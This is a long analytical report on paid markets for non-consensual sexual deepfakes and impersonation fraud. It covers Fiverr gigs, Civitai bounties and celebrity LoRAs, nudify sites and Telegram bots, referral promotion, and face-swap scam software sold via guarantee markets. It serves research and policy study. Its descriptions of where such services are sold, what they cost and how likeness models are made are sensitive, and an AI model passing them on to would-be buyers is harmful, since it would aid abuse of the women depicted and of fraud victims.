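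Penalties range from a warning that expires after 90 days to permanent suspension. Some are fairly mild. Fiverr may declare a freelancer ineligible to sell for offering prohibited services, but the freelancer can still complete active orders and withdraw the money from finished ones. Fiverr should immediately stop any active order for a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it.

Dawoud and colleagues sent Fiverr their findings before publication, along with a list of gigs that appeared to break its rules. They report no reply and do not say whether any of the gigs came down. In the EU in 2024, Fiverr received 78,376 notices about "inappropriate" gigs and, on its own initiative, rejected 44,086 gigs as prohibited services. Neither figure separates sexual or deepfake gigs from other banned services, such as fake reviews. The marketplace integrity chapter of Fiverr's *Impact Report 2025*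 lists 923 intellectual property claims but gives no number for adult content or deepfakes.

All of the 2024 figures also predate the study. Checking whether supply on Fiverr has fallen since November 2025 would require repeating the search with the same phrases and classifier, and reviewing a sample of gigs by eye in case sellers had changed their wording. There is weak evidence that related work remained on sale. *Fraudsters Are Using AI to Sell Fake Videos of Influencers on Fiverr* (Delgado, 2026), an article reposted by a security company, reported the problem in May.

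Nobody has published a comparable count for other freelance sites such as Upwork or Freelancer, and Dawoud and colleagues leave that to future research. The share of explicit gigs on those sites may differ, since sites screen and display sellers' offers differently. Sellers have long offered banned services on Fiverr. In *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces* (2014), Lee, Webb and Ge described sellers who offered to manipulate social networks and search engines for pay. The default price of a gig was then $5.

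### Screening sellers and checking consent

Dawoud and colleagues recommend stricter review of the searches where explicit gigs cluster. This would be inexpensive and make the gigs harder for buyers to find. But word lists alone work poorly. In the researchers' test, a short list of explicit terms caught 34.2% of the explicit gigs. The full set of 21 phrases caught 58.1%, but about a third of the gigs it flagged were not explicit. Fiverr already used keyword flags and machine learning in 2024, so it's unclear how much another list would add.

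The researchers also propose screening by a language model, citing their classifier's perfect precision. That result may not hold across a whole marketplace, where explicit gigs are much rarer than in a sample chosen to contain them. Suppose 1% of a million gigs are explicit, and the model catches 71.4% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 7,140 explicit gigs and 4,950 innocent ones, so about four in ten flags would be wrong. That makes it a poor basis for automatic bans, but it could still help human reviewers by narrowing a million gigs to about 12,000.

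Their most targeted proposal is that marketplaces could require sellers who work from reference photos or train custom models to verify consent, or could ban photos of identifiable people altogether. The researchers concede that no system yet exists to verify that a photo belongs to the person submitting it. Fiverr has a verification process for freelancers, but the person whose consent matters is often neither the freelancer nor the buyer. A marketplace could ask the person depicted to appear in a short live video and compare her face with the photos. That would stop a buyer who has only a former girlfriend's holiday pictures, unless he sent them to the seller outside the site. It would also require collecting face data from many people who only want a professional headshot.

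Fiverr already bans all explicit orders, so a consent check would not change whether they are allowed. It would be more useful for ordinary portrait and avatar work, where a seller might train a model on someone's face for an apparently innocent order and the buyer could later use the model to make sexual images. A consent check could also help a marketplace that wanted to allow consensual adult work.

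Another proposal, coordination with OnlyFans and Instagram, could expose fake personas because the people running them need a public audience. It would not stop a man from ordering pictures of a colleague and keeping them to himself. Only the marketplace can stop that sale, and it would have to check what the buyer uploads and what the seller delivers as well as the wording of the listing.

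## Bounties and the trade in reusable likeness models

On the model host Civitai, a buyer could post a bounty and wait for makers to respond, whereas a Fiverr buyer has to find a seller. Most bounties were for a LoRA instead of a finished picture, unlike most commissions and gigs. Below, "likeness model" means a LoRA, or occasionally a full model, that depicts one real person.

Civitai opened in 2022 and raised more than $5 million in venture funding, some of it from Andreessen Horowitz. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users. The main source on its bounties is *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, in which Shalmoli Ghosh, Matthew DeVerna and Filippo Menczer examined 4,847 requests posted from October 2023, when the feature was new, to January 2025.

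### How a bounty works

The requester writes a title and description, chooses the type of work (such as a LoRA, image or video) and uploads example images. They also set a deadline and offer a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which users could buy at 1,000 to the dollar. Other users submit entries, and the requester gives the reward to one or more of them.

A bounty puts most of the risk of a deal on the makers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a requester offers 6,000 Buzz ($6) for a LoRA and three makers each submit one. The requester can compare the finished files before choosing, and two of the makers get nothing for their work. On MrDeepFakes, by contrast, a buyer relied on badges and reviews to judge whether a stranger would deliver.

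Bounties also seem to have worked for requesters, who had awarded 84.1% of them when the researchers collected the data. Another 14.4% had expired, and the rest were still open. These figures cover requests of every kind, including cartoon characters and logos, so the award rate for real people may differ.

Journalists noticed the potential for abuse within weeks. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the first bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a person with no significant public presence online. An Instagram influencer named in another bounty told 404 Media she did not know what she could do about it.

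### What requesters wanted and what they paid

About 62% of the bounties were for LoRAs and 30% were for images. By theme, 48% were explicit and 30% were for fictional characters, the next largest group. Explicit requests made up 69% of video bounties, the highest share of any type, and 47% of LoRA bounties.

"Explicit" is a loose label here. The researchers relied mainly on Civitai's ratings of example images and counted a bounty as explicit if any of its images was rated R or higher. An R rating can mean partial nudity or graphic violence. Only 17% of bounties had an image with the top rating, XXX. OpenAI's moderation tool, run on the same images, agreed with Civitai's ratings on 77% of bounties, and on 84% if R counted as safe. Some requests were explicit only in their wording, which is why the explicit share is higher by theme (48%) than by image rating (43%).

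The weekly share of explicit requests passed 50% by September 2024 and kept rising, though this could happen without any growth in the number of explicit requests. Civitai's August 2024 ban on bounties for likenesses of real people may have contributed slightly, because nearly all of the requests it targeted were non-explicit. These made up about 6% of all bounties, so removing them all would have raised the overall explicit share only from 48% to 51%.

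The rewards offered averaged $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others. Explicit requests accounted for about $13,800 in total and the rest for about $13,500, so the whole market amounted to roughly $27,300 in fifteen months, less than a fifth of the estimated revenue from explicit gigs on Fiverr.

These dollar figures are what the Buzz would have cost to buy. They don't measure how much cash requesters spent, since a requester may have earned the Buzz on the site, for example from tips. But selling Buzz for real money made Civitai dependent on payment companies, and it later lost its card processing.

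### Requests for real people

The researchers confirmed 323 bounties for deepfakes of real people, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women (290 in an earlier version of the paper), and only 24 were classed as explicit. Actors were by far the largest group of targets, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

To find these bounties, the researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to screen every request, and a person checked each one it flagged. For non-explicit bounties, they gave the model the text and the example images. It flagged 315, and the reviewer rejected 16 of them. For explicit bounties, they gave it only the titles and descriptions, because GPT models refused to process the most graphic images. It flagged 31 of these, and the reviewer rejected seven.

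The figure of 24 is therefore a minimum. The software and the reviewer would both have missed an explicit request that showed a woman's photographs without naming her, and a private person is more likely than a film star to be shown without a name.

The non-explicit label is also weak evidence of what a requester planned to do. Someone who wants a likeness model can illustrate the request with ordinary portraits, download the finished model, and make sexual images on their own computer. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people throughout the period, so a requester who planned to make them had a strong reason to post only clothed examples. Some of the 299 non-explicit requests were surely for synthetic intimate imagery, and others were for fan art or parody, but the bounty pages can't show how many fall into each group.

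Three requesters said they wanted a model of themselves. A fourth said the woman in the photographs was his wife, but only after other users had publicly questioned the request. Civitai had no procedure for confirming these claims, so makers had to decide whether to believe a stranger, much as sellers on MrDeepFakes did.

The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake bounties, while the equivalent share for explicit bounties in general was 49%. The Gini coefficient for deepfake requests was 0.45, well below the figure for sellers' revenue on Fiverr. Banning the most active requesters would have removed at most about half of the requests, and only if those users did not return under new names.

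### The notice and the August 2024 ban

Civitai placed a notice on some bounties for likenesses of real people, stating that it permitted only work-safe images and non-commercial use. The notice also gave the person depicted, or a legal representative, a way to request the bounty's removal. The non-commercial condition is odd because the bounties themselves offered payment.

| Bounties for real people | Number | With the notice | Share | 95% range |
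|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not explicit | 299 | 256 | 85.6% | 81% to 89% |
| Explicit | 24 | 14 | 58.3% | 39% to 76% |

The notice was less common on the explicit requests, where it mattered most, but 24 cases are too few to establish how much less. It appeared on 14 of them, which is reasonably compatible with any underlying rate between roughly 39% and 76%, assuming each explicit request had the same chance of carrying it. The ranges in the last column don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but it could be as small as 10 percentage points or as large as 47. The notice was missing from ten explicit requests and 43 others.

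Civitai has not explained how it decided which bounties got the notice. The researchers suggest that either software detected real people or requesters declared them. If Civitai relied on declarations, requesters who wanted explicit material would have been the least likely to make them. Even a notice on every page would have had a limited effect, because the target could use it only if she found out about the bounty.

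In August 2024 Civitai went further and banned all bounties for real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found that such requests continued after the ban, so enforcement was incomplete, though the ban may still have prevented most of them. Deepfake bounties averaged only about 21 a month over the whole period, so only a large change would stand out from ordinary variation.

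A more basic weakness was that the ban only stopped people from offering rewards for likeness models. Civitai continued to host such models and let anyone download them until it announced their removal in May 2025.

### Why one small reward can supply many people

A picture made to order serves the person who ordered it, and making another takes more of the maker's time. With a likeness model, nearly all the work and expense comes at the start. Once the model is made, it can be copied for free, and each new picture takes only a little electricity and a few moments of computing.

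The average cost of a picture is the reward divided by the number of pictures that everyone makes with the file, plus the small cost of generating each one. In an invented example, a man pays a $6 reward for a model, keeps it to himself and makes 100 pictures, so the reward comes to six cents a picture. If the maker also publishes the model and 400 other people make ten pictures each, the total rises to 4,100 and the reward comes to about 0.15 cents a picture. Only the requester paid, and he has no control over what the other 400 people do with the model.

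The price paid is a poor guide to the damage that can follow. A $600 package on Fiverr might produce a few dozen pictures, while a $6 bounty for a reusable model can leave a woman exposed to new ones for years.

Making the file takes little effort. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that some makers used as few as 20 photographs, and that training can take about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The researchers took the training time from an online tutorial that advertised it and did not test it themselves, and it excludes collecting the photographs. Even a few hours of work would help explain why makers competed for such small sums.

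Because likeness models are easy to copy, people also have a reason not to pay for them. Someone who wants pictures of a famous actor can probably find a free model of her, or may wait for another fan to pay for one. Someone who wants a model of a colleague would probably have to commission it himself. Most of the public bounties were for performers, even though this difference should push paid requests towards obscure people. One explanation is that a man who wants a model of someone he knows would order it privately rather than post her photographs on a public page.

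### Nearly 35,000 models

Bounties added to the stock of likeness models on Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of 433 downloads per model. Demand extended beyond a few famous people. The 100 most popular models averaged about 14,300 downloads each but accounted for less than a tenth of the total, and the rest averaged 392.

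The researchers worked only with metadata, meaning the names, tags, descriptions, dates and download counts that Civitai makes available to software. They made no images with the models, for ethical reasons. Using metadata let them cover the whole site, but it leaves several gaps.

The count depends on uploaders tagging their models honestly. It includes some people who are not celebrities in the ordinary sense, such as a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. It leaves out models that uploaders tagged differently or never published, probably including most models of former partners and classmates.

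Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of images made. One person may download a model twice or never use it, and another may make thousands of images with it. The 14.9 million downloads indicate how widely the models spread, but nobody knows how many sexual images people made with them.

The evidence of sexual intent is mixed. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", and about 8.6% carried a tag identifying the subject as a porn performer. Only 77 models had the tag "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Because Civitai banned sexual images of real people, uploaders had reason to avoid explicit tags, so these counts could be far too low. But in some of the 765 descriptions that mentioned "porn", the uploader was discouraging people from making it. One uploader said that explicit training pictures had biased the model towards explicit results.

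The finding that 96% of likeness models targeted women comes from a smaller set of models. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger and more general model host, for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, which refer to popular families of base models. They dropped rarely downloaded ones, sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand, and identified 2,083 that depicted real people. Going by the names, they judged that 2,008 of these depicted women. In their public summary of the study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) gave the 96% alongside the figure of nearly 35,000 without explaining that the two figures come from different sets.

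The percentage is still probably about right for the larger set. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted individual women, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. Only a fifth of the 34,439 models had a gender tag, but among those, "female" outnumbered "male" by about 70 to one.

### Who makes the models, and for what

Bounties can account for only a small part of this stock of 34,439 models. If each of the 323 deepfake requests had produced one celebrity model, the total would be less than 1% of the stock. Some requests may have led to several models, since makers compete, but others were for images or went unfulfilled. By December 2024, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month, more than a hundred times the average rate of deepfake bounties.

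Tips gave makers little incentive either. Models of celebrities had received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Most makers must have had other reasons to share their work, such as status, enthusiasm or the hope of finding customers elsewhere.

The 2,804 people who uploaded celebrity models averaged 12 each, although about half had shared just one. The most prolific had uploaded 975, or 2.8% of the total. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, which would slow new uploads but would not remove copies already downloaded.

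Some makers earn money away from the model host. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 models on eight hosts whose makers advertised them for uses the hosts prohibit or restrict, mainly sexual content and copyrighted characters. Makers often used free models as advertising. One published a light version on Civitai and sold the full version on Patreon. Another offered custom LoRA training through a Ko-fi page that had recorded more than 3,000 payments, though these included sales of images and ready-made LoRAs.

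The largest operation they found linked 668 models to an order form with prices for 649 characters and art styles, and to a document displaying 914 completed commissions, by the seller's own count. It dealt mainly in pornography and fictional characters, but the same business model could work for likenesses of real people.

Only 935 of the models in the study by Wang and colleagues depicted real people. That is far below 34,439, but their data run to May 2026, a year after Civitai announced that it would remove such models, and they searched by keyword, whereas the larger count covered everything under one tag. In 16 cases, the maker named an online creator and said that the training pictures came from her social media. One maker had used pictures from the target's accounts on four services, including material she sold to subscribers on OnlyFans.

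### How long a model stays useful

Copies of a model spread well beyond the site where it first appears. Wang and colleagues found that about 41% of the models in their study were mirrored from other sites. They also found 997 that were still available through an archive after Civitai had removed them. Both figures are evidence of how easily these files survive, but they cover every kind of prohibited model and don't count likeness models separately.

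Forum users also share models, usually for free. Medeiros and colleagues counted 797 mentions of LoRAs by the most influential contributors on 4chan, more than of any other resource. They also found that three quarters of the people who asked for resources wanted tools for making images themselves. Some likeness models also remain on large mainstream hosts. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) covered an investigation of that site in July 2026.

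A likeness LoRA made for one family of base models generally won't work with another, so when a better base model comes out, people who want its quality need a new LoRA of the same woman. Flux, which made more realistic pictures than earlier open models, came out in August 2024, the month of Civitai's bounty ban, and uploads of celebrity models jumped. By December, 44.3% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. Some of these were probably new versions of existing models, so the count of models overstates the number of people depicted. Anyone who kept an older LoRA and a compatible base model can still use them.

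## Self-service apps, bots and paid referrals

A person who downloads a likeness model still needs a suitable computer, a compatible base model and some practice. A nudify app removes those requirements because the operator's server generates the image, sometimes within 15 seconds.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, notes that earlier face-swap tools took substantial expertise to use. Most people who wanted a convincing fake therefore had to find a maker, agree on a price and wait. Nudify apps automate the maker's work, so buyers no longer have to negotiate with a person who might refuse the order. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) distinguishes between AI models and the interfaces that make them easy to use. Many operators sell only the interface and run it on a model that someone else released for free.

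### Twenty websites in 2024

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these services. The researchers collected names from campaign groups and articles ranking the "top" apps until no new ones appeared. They found 24 websites, four of which had gone offline by July 2024. They went through the other 20 as a customer would but uploaded no photos for ethical reasons, so their findings cover what the sites advertised, which may differ from what the sites delivered.

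Eighteen of the sites used AI to undress the person in a photo. One offered face swaps, and one passed the photo to a human "expert" who used AI tools. Nineteen specialised in images of women. Nine could also place the person in a sexual scene.

Many of the paid extras were ordinary software upgrades, such as priority in the queue (ten sites) or the removal of a watermark (seven). Four sites charged customers to save their history, and two charged to delete it. The researchers found no information about what happened to customers' uploaded photos. They could create accounts on 17 sites, but only one let them delete the account.

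Five sites sold access to their model through an API, which lets another business send in photos and sell the results under its own name. Several apparent competitors may therefore depend on one supplier. Prices for API access ranged from $20 to $299, with a mean of $92. ISD found further signs of concentration in 2026, when it examined 28 busy sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator. Counting websites therefore overstates the number of businesses, and an operator with several sites can lose one and keep trading.

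Seventeen of the 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency, including five that accepted only cryptocurrency. Four offered a 10% to 20% discount for using it. Eight sites accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards.

Of the 20 sites in the 2024 sample, twelve let customers sign in with a Google account, four with Discord, three with Apple and one with Twitter. Google sign-in was about as common in later samples. Lakatos's July 2025 Indicator investigation, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found it on 53 of 85 sites, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found it on six of ten. Google could withdraw this service, but a site can easily replace it with e-mail registration, and four of the 20 sites in the 2024 sample required no login to make images.

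### Consent and age

Ten of the 20 sites stated in their terms of service that customers needed the consent of the person in the photo. Seven of these also mentioned consent at the age prompt or before generating an image. None checked for consent. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the research, notes that some sites offered to collect photos directly from Instagram, which is hard to reconcile with a consent requirement.

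Seven sites required the person pictured to be an adult, but only in their terms of service. Fourteen asked customers to confirm with one click that they were adults themselves, and the other six did not.

The UK has required robust age checks on pornography sites since July 2025. In April 2026, ISD found 163 sites accessible from the UK that offered nudify tools. Two verified users' ages, 61 only asked users to click to confirm their age, and 100 did neither.

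Gibson and colleagues suggest that a service meant for consenting adults could do what some pornography sites do and check performers' identity documents, then compare their faces with the uploaded material. These checks would add cost and require the service to hold sensitive identity data. They would also turn away anyone using a photo of a colleague or former partner, so an operator that depends on those customers has little reason to adopt them.

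### What a picture costs

At the cheapest paid tier, the 19 automated sites charged an average of $0.31 per image, with prices from $0.06 to $1.00. Four sold a single subscription, at an average of $16 a month. The others had several tiers, and the more expensive tiers unlocked features or made extra credits cheaper. The site with human experts charged $20 per image.

| Route | Price | What the buyer gets |
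|---|---|---|
| Commission on MrDeepFakes, to 2023 | $87.50 on average | A custom video |
| Fiverr gig, 2025 | Category medians of $10 to $25 | A basic package |
| Explicit bounty on Civitai, 2023 to 2025 | $6.00 on average | Usually a reusable LoRA |
| Human-assisted nudify site, 2024 | $20 | One image |
| Automated nudify site, 2024 | $0.31 on average | One image, bought as part of a plan |

For the price of one commissioned video, a customer could buy about 280 automated images. The researchers' summary gives an average of $0.64 per image, with no explanation of why this differs from the paper, and at that price the customer could buy about 137. Both figures compare a video made to order with still pictures that offer few options.

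The price per image also understates the cost of a first purchase, because the cheapest plans ranged from $1 to $30 a month. A man who makes one picture on a $10 plan pays about as much as he would for a cheap Fiverr gig. He saves money with repeated use, because he can try a second woman's photo at no extra charge, while a human seller would normally charge again.

Free trials bring customers to that first payment. Eight sites offered free undressing in 2024, but blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark.

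ISD's figures don't clearly support its claim that competition has since driven prices down significantly. Its 2026 range of $0.10 to $0.50 per generation includes the 2024 average, and it says elsewhere that prices start at about $1 per picture.

### Estimating website traffic

Researchers can't see an operator's customer records, so they estimate traffic with commercial analytics tools. ISD used SimilarWeb, which estimates how many people visit a site. These estimates are better at showing rough scale than exact numbers. SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the 181 sites that ISD examined in 2026. An earlier ISD analysis, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, covered 31 sites in May 2025.

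| Source | Period | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, cited by ISD | One month in 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors |
| ISD | May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| Lakatos | Six months to mid-2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

The table does not show that the audience doubled between 2025 and 2026, because visits and unique visitors are different measures. A person who opens one site five times in a month makes five visits but counts as one unique visitor. Someone who tries three sites counts as three unique visitors when the sites' totals are added together, so the 40.1 million total can count the same person more than once.

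The choice of sites affects visit counts even more. ISD's ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months. That is about 54 million a month, more than five times the figure for Indicator's ten sites in October 2025. Growth in the trade over a few months is very unlikely to explain the gap. ISD included face-swap sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards against sexual use, and many of their visitors may have wanted an ordinary edit. Its total excludes phone apps, Telegram and any sites its searches missed.

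Following the same sites over time gives a better indication of growth. Traffic to the ten sites Indicator followed rose by 4% in six months. Over roughly the same period, visits to the main domain of Clothoff, an app that often appears in news reports, more than doubled to 1.98 million. If Clothoff is one of the ten, its gain of about a million visits exceeds the group's total increase of about 400,000, so the other nine together must have lost visits, and some of Clothoff's apparent growth is probably customers switching from other sites.

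### Estimating income

The most widely cited income figure is about $36 million a year for the 85 sites Lakatos studied. It came from a manual review of the sites and data from outside analytics companies, and is turnover, not profit. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* notes that the figure excludes Telegram. It also describes the 18.5 million visitors as a six-month total, but this must be a monthly average, because ten of the leading sites alone were getting nearly 10 million visits a month.

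The estimated income of $36 million a year works out to $3 million a month, or about 16 cents per monthly visitor. If paying customers spend $10 to $20 a month, 0.8% to 1.6% of visitors must be paying. That rate is plausible for a service with free trials, but the operators have not published the true one. If only half as many people pay, the total falls to $18 million.

ISD found a site whose operator claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a share of the sales they bring in, at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The operator may have inflated the number to attract more affiliates, and ISD does not say how many years the payments cover.

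### Telegram bots

A Telegram bot is an automated account inside the messaging app. The customer sends it a photo and receives the altered picture in reply, so the operator doesn't need a website. Most of these bots accept Stars, an in-app currency that customers can buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

WIRED found at least 50 Telegram deepfake bots in 2024, and the monthly user counts shown for them added up to more than 4 million, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's report *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*. Someone who used three bots is counted three times, and the total includes people who opened a bot but never made or bought a picture. It leaves out any bots that WIRED didn't find.

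In January 2026, the Guardian reported that millions of people had created deepfake nudes on Telegram. That figure is consistent with WIRED's total but too imprecise to show whether use had grown since 2024. In March, ISD collected 901 Telegram links from social media posts, kept the 148 channels, groups and bots that were clearly relevant, and found at least 36 nudify bots among them. ISD followed links from public posts and would have missed bots that people share privately, so its lower number is not evidence of decline. ISD did not estimate what the bots earn.

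Deleting a bot may do little harm to the business behind it. CIR describes bots as storefronts whose customers, money and computing power are often elsewhere. Some include instructions for users on where to go if Telegram removes the bot.

### Requests that go unanswered

Instead of using an app, people can ask strangers for images for free, but only 62 of the 17,702 image requests on 4chan were met, although 41.6% drew some kind of reaction. Medeiros and colleagues counted a request as met if someone replied with media or a resource such as a LoRA. Including requests for tools and advice, 983 of 26,523 (3.7%) were met.

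The software classed 3,625 posts as responses to requests. Even if each had satisfied a different image request, about four in five image requests would still have gone unfulfilled.

Medeiros and colleagues suggest that these failures may push people to learn the tools or pay for an app. They present evidence of people learning, but they did not follow anyone from an unanswered request to a purchase. The 4chan users they studied were unenthusiastic about paid apps. Only 284 of 282,154 posts mentioned one, and 30% of reactions to links for such products were negative. However, these data would not show whether someone gave up on the forum and bought credits elsewhere.

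### Paying customers to advertise

Eight of the 20 sites in the 2024 sample had affiliate schemes, which pay selected promoters a share of sales. The six that disclosed a rate paid between 25% and 50%. Five of the 20 sites had referral schemes, which are open to every customer and typically give two or three credits for each new user.

Suppose an app gives a customer two credits whenever someone he refers buys a plan. He has run out of credits, so he posts his referral link on a forum, and three strangers use it and spend $10 each. He receives six credits, worth $1.86 at the 2024 average price if each credit buys one image. The operator receives $30, and the reward costs it only the computing for six images. The three new customers now have their own links and the same reason to post them. Under an affiliate scheme with a 40% share, the first customer would have earned $12 instead.

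Medeiros and colleagues searched 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content for the names of known nudify apps. They found 3,683 that named an app, and 2,456 of these (66.7%) contained a referral link. Only one of the 3,683 mentioned consent. The search would have missed apps that were not on the list, but when the researchers checked 400 of the results by hand, all but one did name an app.

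The links came from 1,021 users, who posted an average of 2.4 each, and even the ten most active posted on fewer than 15 of the 165 days. Banning the most active accounts would therefore remove little of the promotion. Many users added their links beneath someone else's popular post, and one such post drew 380 further replies with referral links. Some repliers posted up to ten times in quick succession, which suggests that some accounts were automated. Other users agreed to open each other's links.

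Operators and their associates use automation on a much larger scale elsewhere. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* identified about 45,000 X accounts that had promoted a single service since April 2025 and were very probably automated or inauthentic.

Only about 691,000 (0.4%) of the 161 million visits to ISD's top ten sites came directly from Reddit. More than half of all visits were counted as direct, meaning that the analytics tool recorded no link or search leading to the site, and another quarter came from search engines. This is consistent with Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, which found that the most popular services depend on repeat customers and on referrals from adult websites and content creators. Smaller apps with no established audience may rely more on forum links.

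### When one app changed its rewards

Until October 2025, users in the Reddit communities mentioned one app, which Medeiros and colleagues call Application A, far more than any other. That month its operator added a clause to its terms of service reserving the right to end reward programmes and remove credits from customers' accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to alternatives.

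The timing suggests that many people had promoted the app mainly for the credits. The researchers conclude that action by a provider can reduce promotion. This is reasonable, but they studied a single app with no comparison group, and other problems with the service could have contributed to the fall.

The data also can't show whether fewer people used the app, because the study counted public mentions and had no access to sales, logins or images made. A customer who kept buying credits but stopped posting his link would disappear from the count, and one who switched to a competitor might make as many images as before. Use of Application A may well have fallen too, since people who lose credits they earned or bought have good reason to leave. Testing that would require traffic or payment records for the app and its rivals from before and after October.

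## Impersonation sold as a service

Face-swap software can also replace a caller's face with someone else's during a live video call, which makes it useful for fraud as well as for sexual images. Other sellers offer cloned voices, or prepared videos of people saying things they never said. Buyers of nudified photos usually want the picture itself, while a fraudster needs someone else to believe the imitation and send money.

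### Permission, deception and forms of sale

Lawful businesses use the same techniques. A film studio can dub an actor into another language using a copy of his voice, and a company can make training videos with a digital double of an employee who agreed to it. Broadly, this work is legitimate because the person imitated gave permission and the result cheats nobody. Permission alone isn't enough, since a man who rents out his face for a fake investment pitch is still helping a fraud. The software may be much the same in each case, so evidence of a seller's purpose comes mainly from its advertising and customers.

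The form of sale depends on what the buyer needs. A voice message or prepared video is a finished product, so a seller can price it by the minute or clip, as on Fiverr. A live call needs software that runs for as long as the deception lasts, which suits a monthly licence. The fraudster may also need someone to sit in front of the camera, and a seller could supply that person for a wage or a share of the takings.

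Reliable prices for these services are scarce, but prices for other scam tools give some idea of what the same buyers pay. A 2026 report by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reprinted in Asia Times, describes a vendor called Lighthouse that sold kits for building fake websites to collect victims' card details. Lighthouse charged $50 for a full version and $20 for updates and support. Over three years, it received more than 7,000 deposits worth over $1.5 million, or roughly $214 each. Live face-swap software probably costs more, because thousands of buyers can reuse the same website template, while a convincing face may need adjusting for each customer.

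### Haotian AI

The best-documented vendor of live face replacement is Haotian AI, a Chinese-language business that markets its software to scammers. Reporters for 404 Media's *HELLO BOSS*, published in May 2026, obtained a copy and tested it on a Microsoft Teams call. Running on a gaming laptop, the software put the journalist's face on another man, and the fake face stayed convincing as he pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. People who suspect a fake caller are often told to ask for such movements, so that check may no longer be much use. However, this single demonstration does not show how often the software fools strangers.

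The journalist negotiated for weeks to get the software, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. The vendor built it to work with WhatsApp, Zoom, TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Teams. It doesn't need those companies' cooperation, whereas a nudify app on a phone needs a place in an app store.

Haotian AI's advertising strongly suggests that its intended customers are scammers. The security firm TEHTRIS found that the vendor offered its software through Telegram, and that some of its messages seemed aimed directly at "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. The blog post *Haotian AI* (2026) quotes 404 Media's finding that the vendor also demonstrated its tool as a way to impersonate at least one US police department.

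The same investigation linked the vendor to Chinese money-laundering networks and found that it had brought in more than $4 million. That total isn't enough to work out the price or the number of customers. For example, $4 million would be 8,000 payments at a hypothetical price of $500, or 800 payments at $5,000.

### How a guarantor holds the money

A scammer, like a buyer on MrDeepFakes, has little recourse if an anonymous vendor delivers nothing. But Haotian AI sold through a market that held money as security. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, an article by a fraud analyst, describes the vendor as one of thousands of merchants on Huione Guarantee, a network of Telegram channels run by the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* found sellers there advertising deepfake voices and face-changing tools.

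Markets of this kind, known as guarantee markets, protect buyers in two ways. One is escrow, in which the market holds the buyer's payment and releases it to the vendor only after the job is done. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, described this arrangement at Huione's rival Xinbi Guarantee, according to Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans*. Escrow also protects the vendor, who knows that the buyer has already paid.

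The other protection is a deposit that each vendor must post before advertising. Suppose a vendor posts $3,000, persuades five customers to pay him $1,000 each outside escrow, and disappears. The market can use the deposit to repay three of them in full or give all five 60% of their money. The deposit therefore discourages small thefts but not a large one by a vendor who plans never to return.

Deposits at Huione varied with the service, according to *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee*, a July 2025 analysis by TRM Labs, another blockchain-tracing company. Vendors of tools such as phishing kits typically posted a few thousand dollars, and money launderers posted $20,000 to $70,000. TRM gives no figure for face-swap vendors, who presumably paid near the lower end. Even a few thousand dollars is a higher barrier than Fiverr or Civitai set for sellers.

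This system was already familiar to its users. The security firm Flare traces it to Alipay, a Chinese payment service, and Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, where a generation of Chinese internet users learned to trust a platform to hold the money in deals between strangers.

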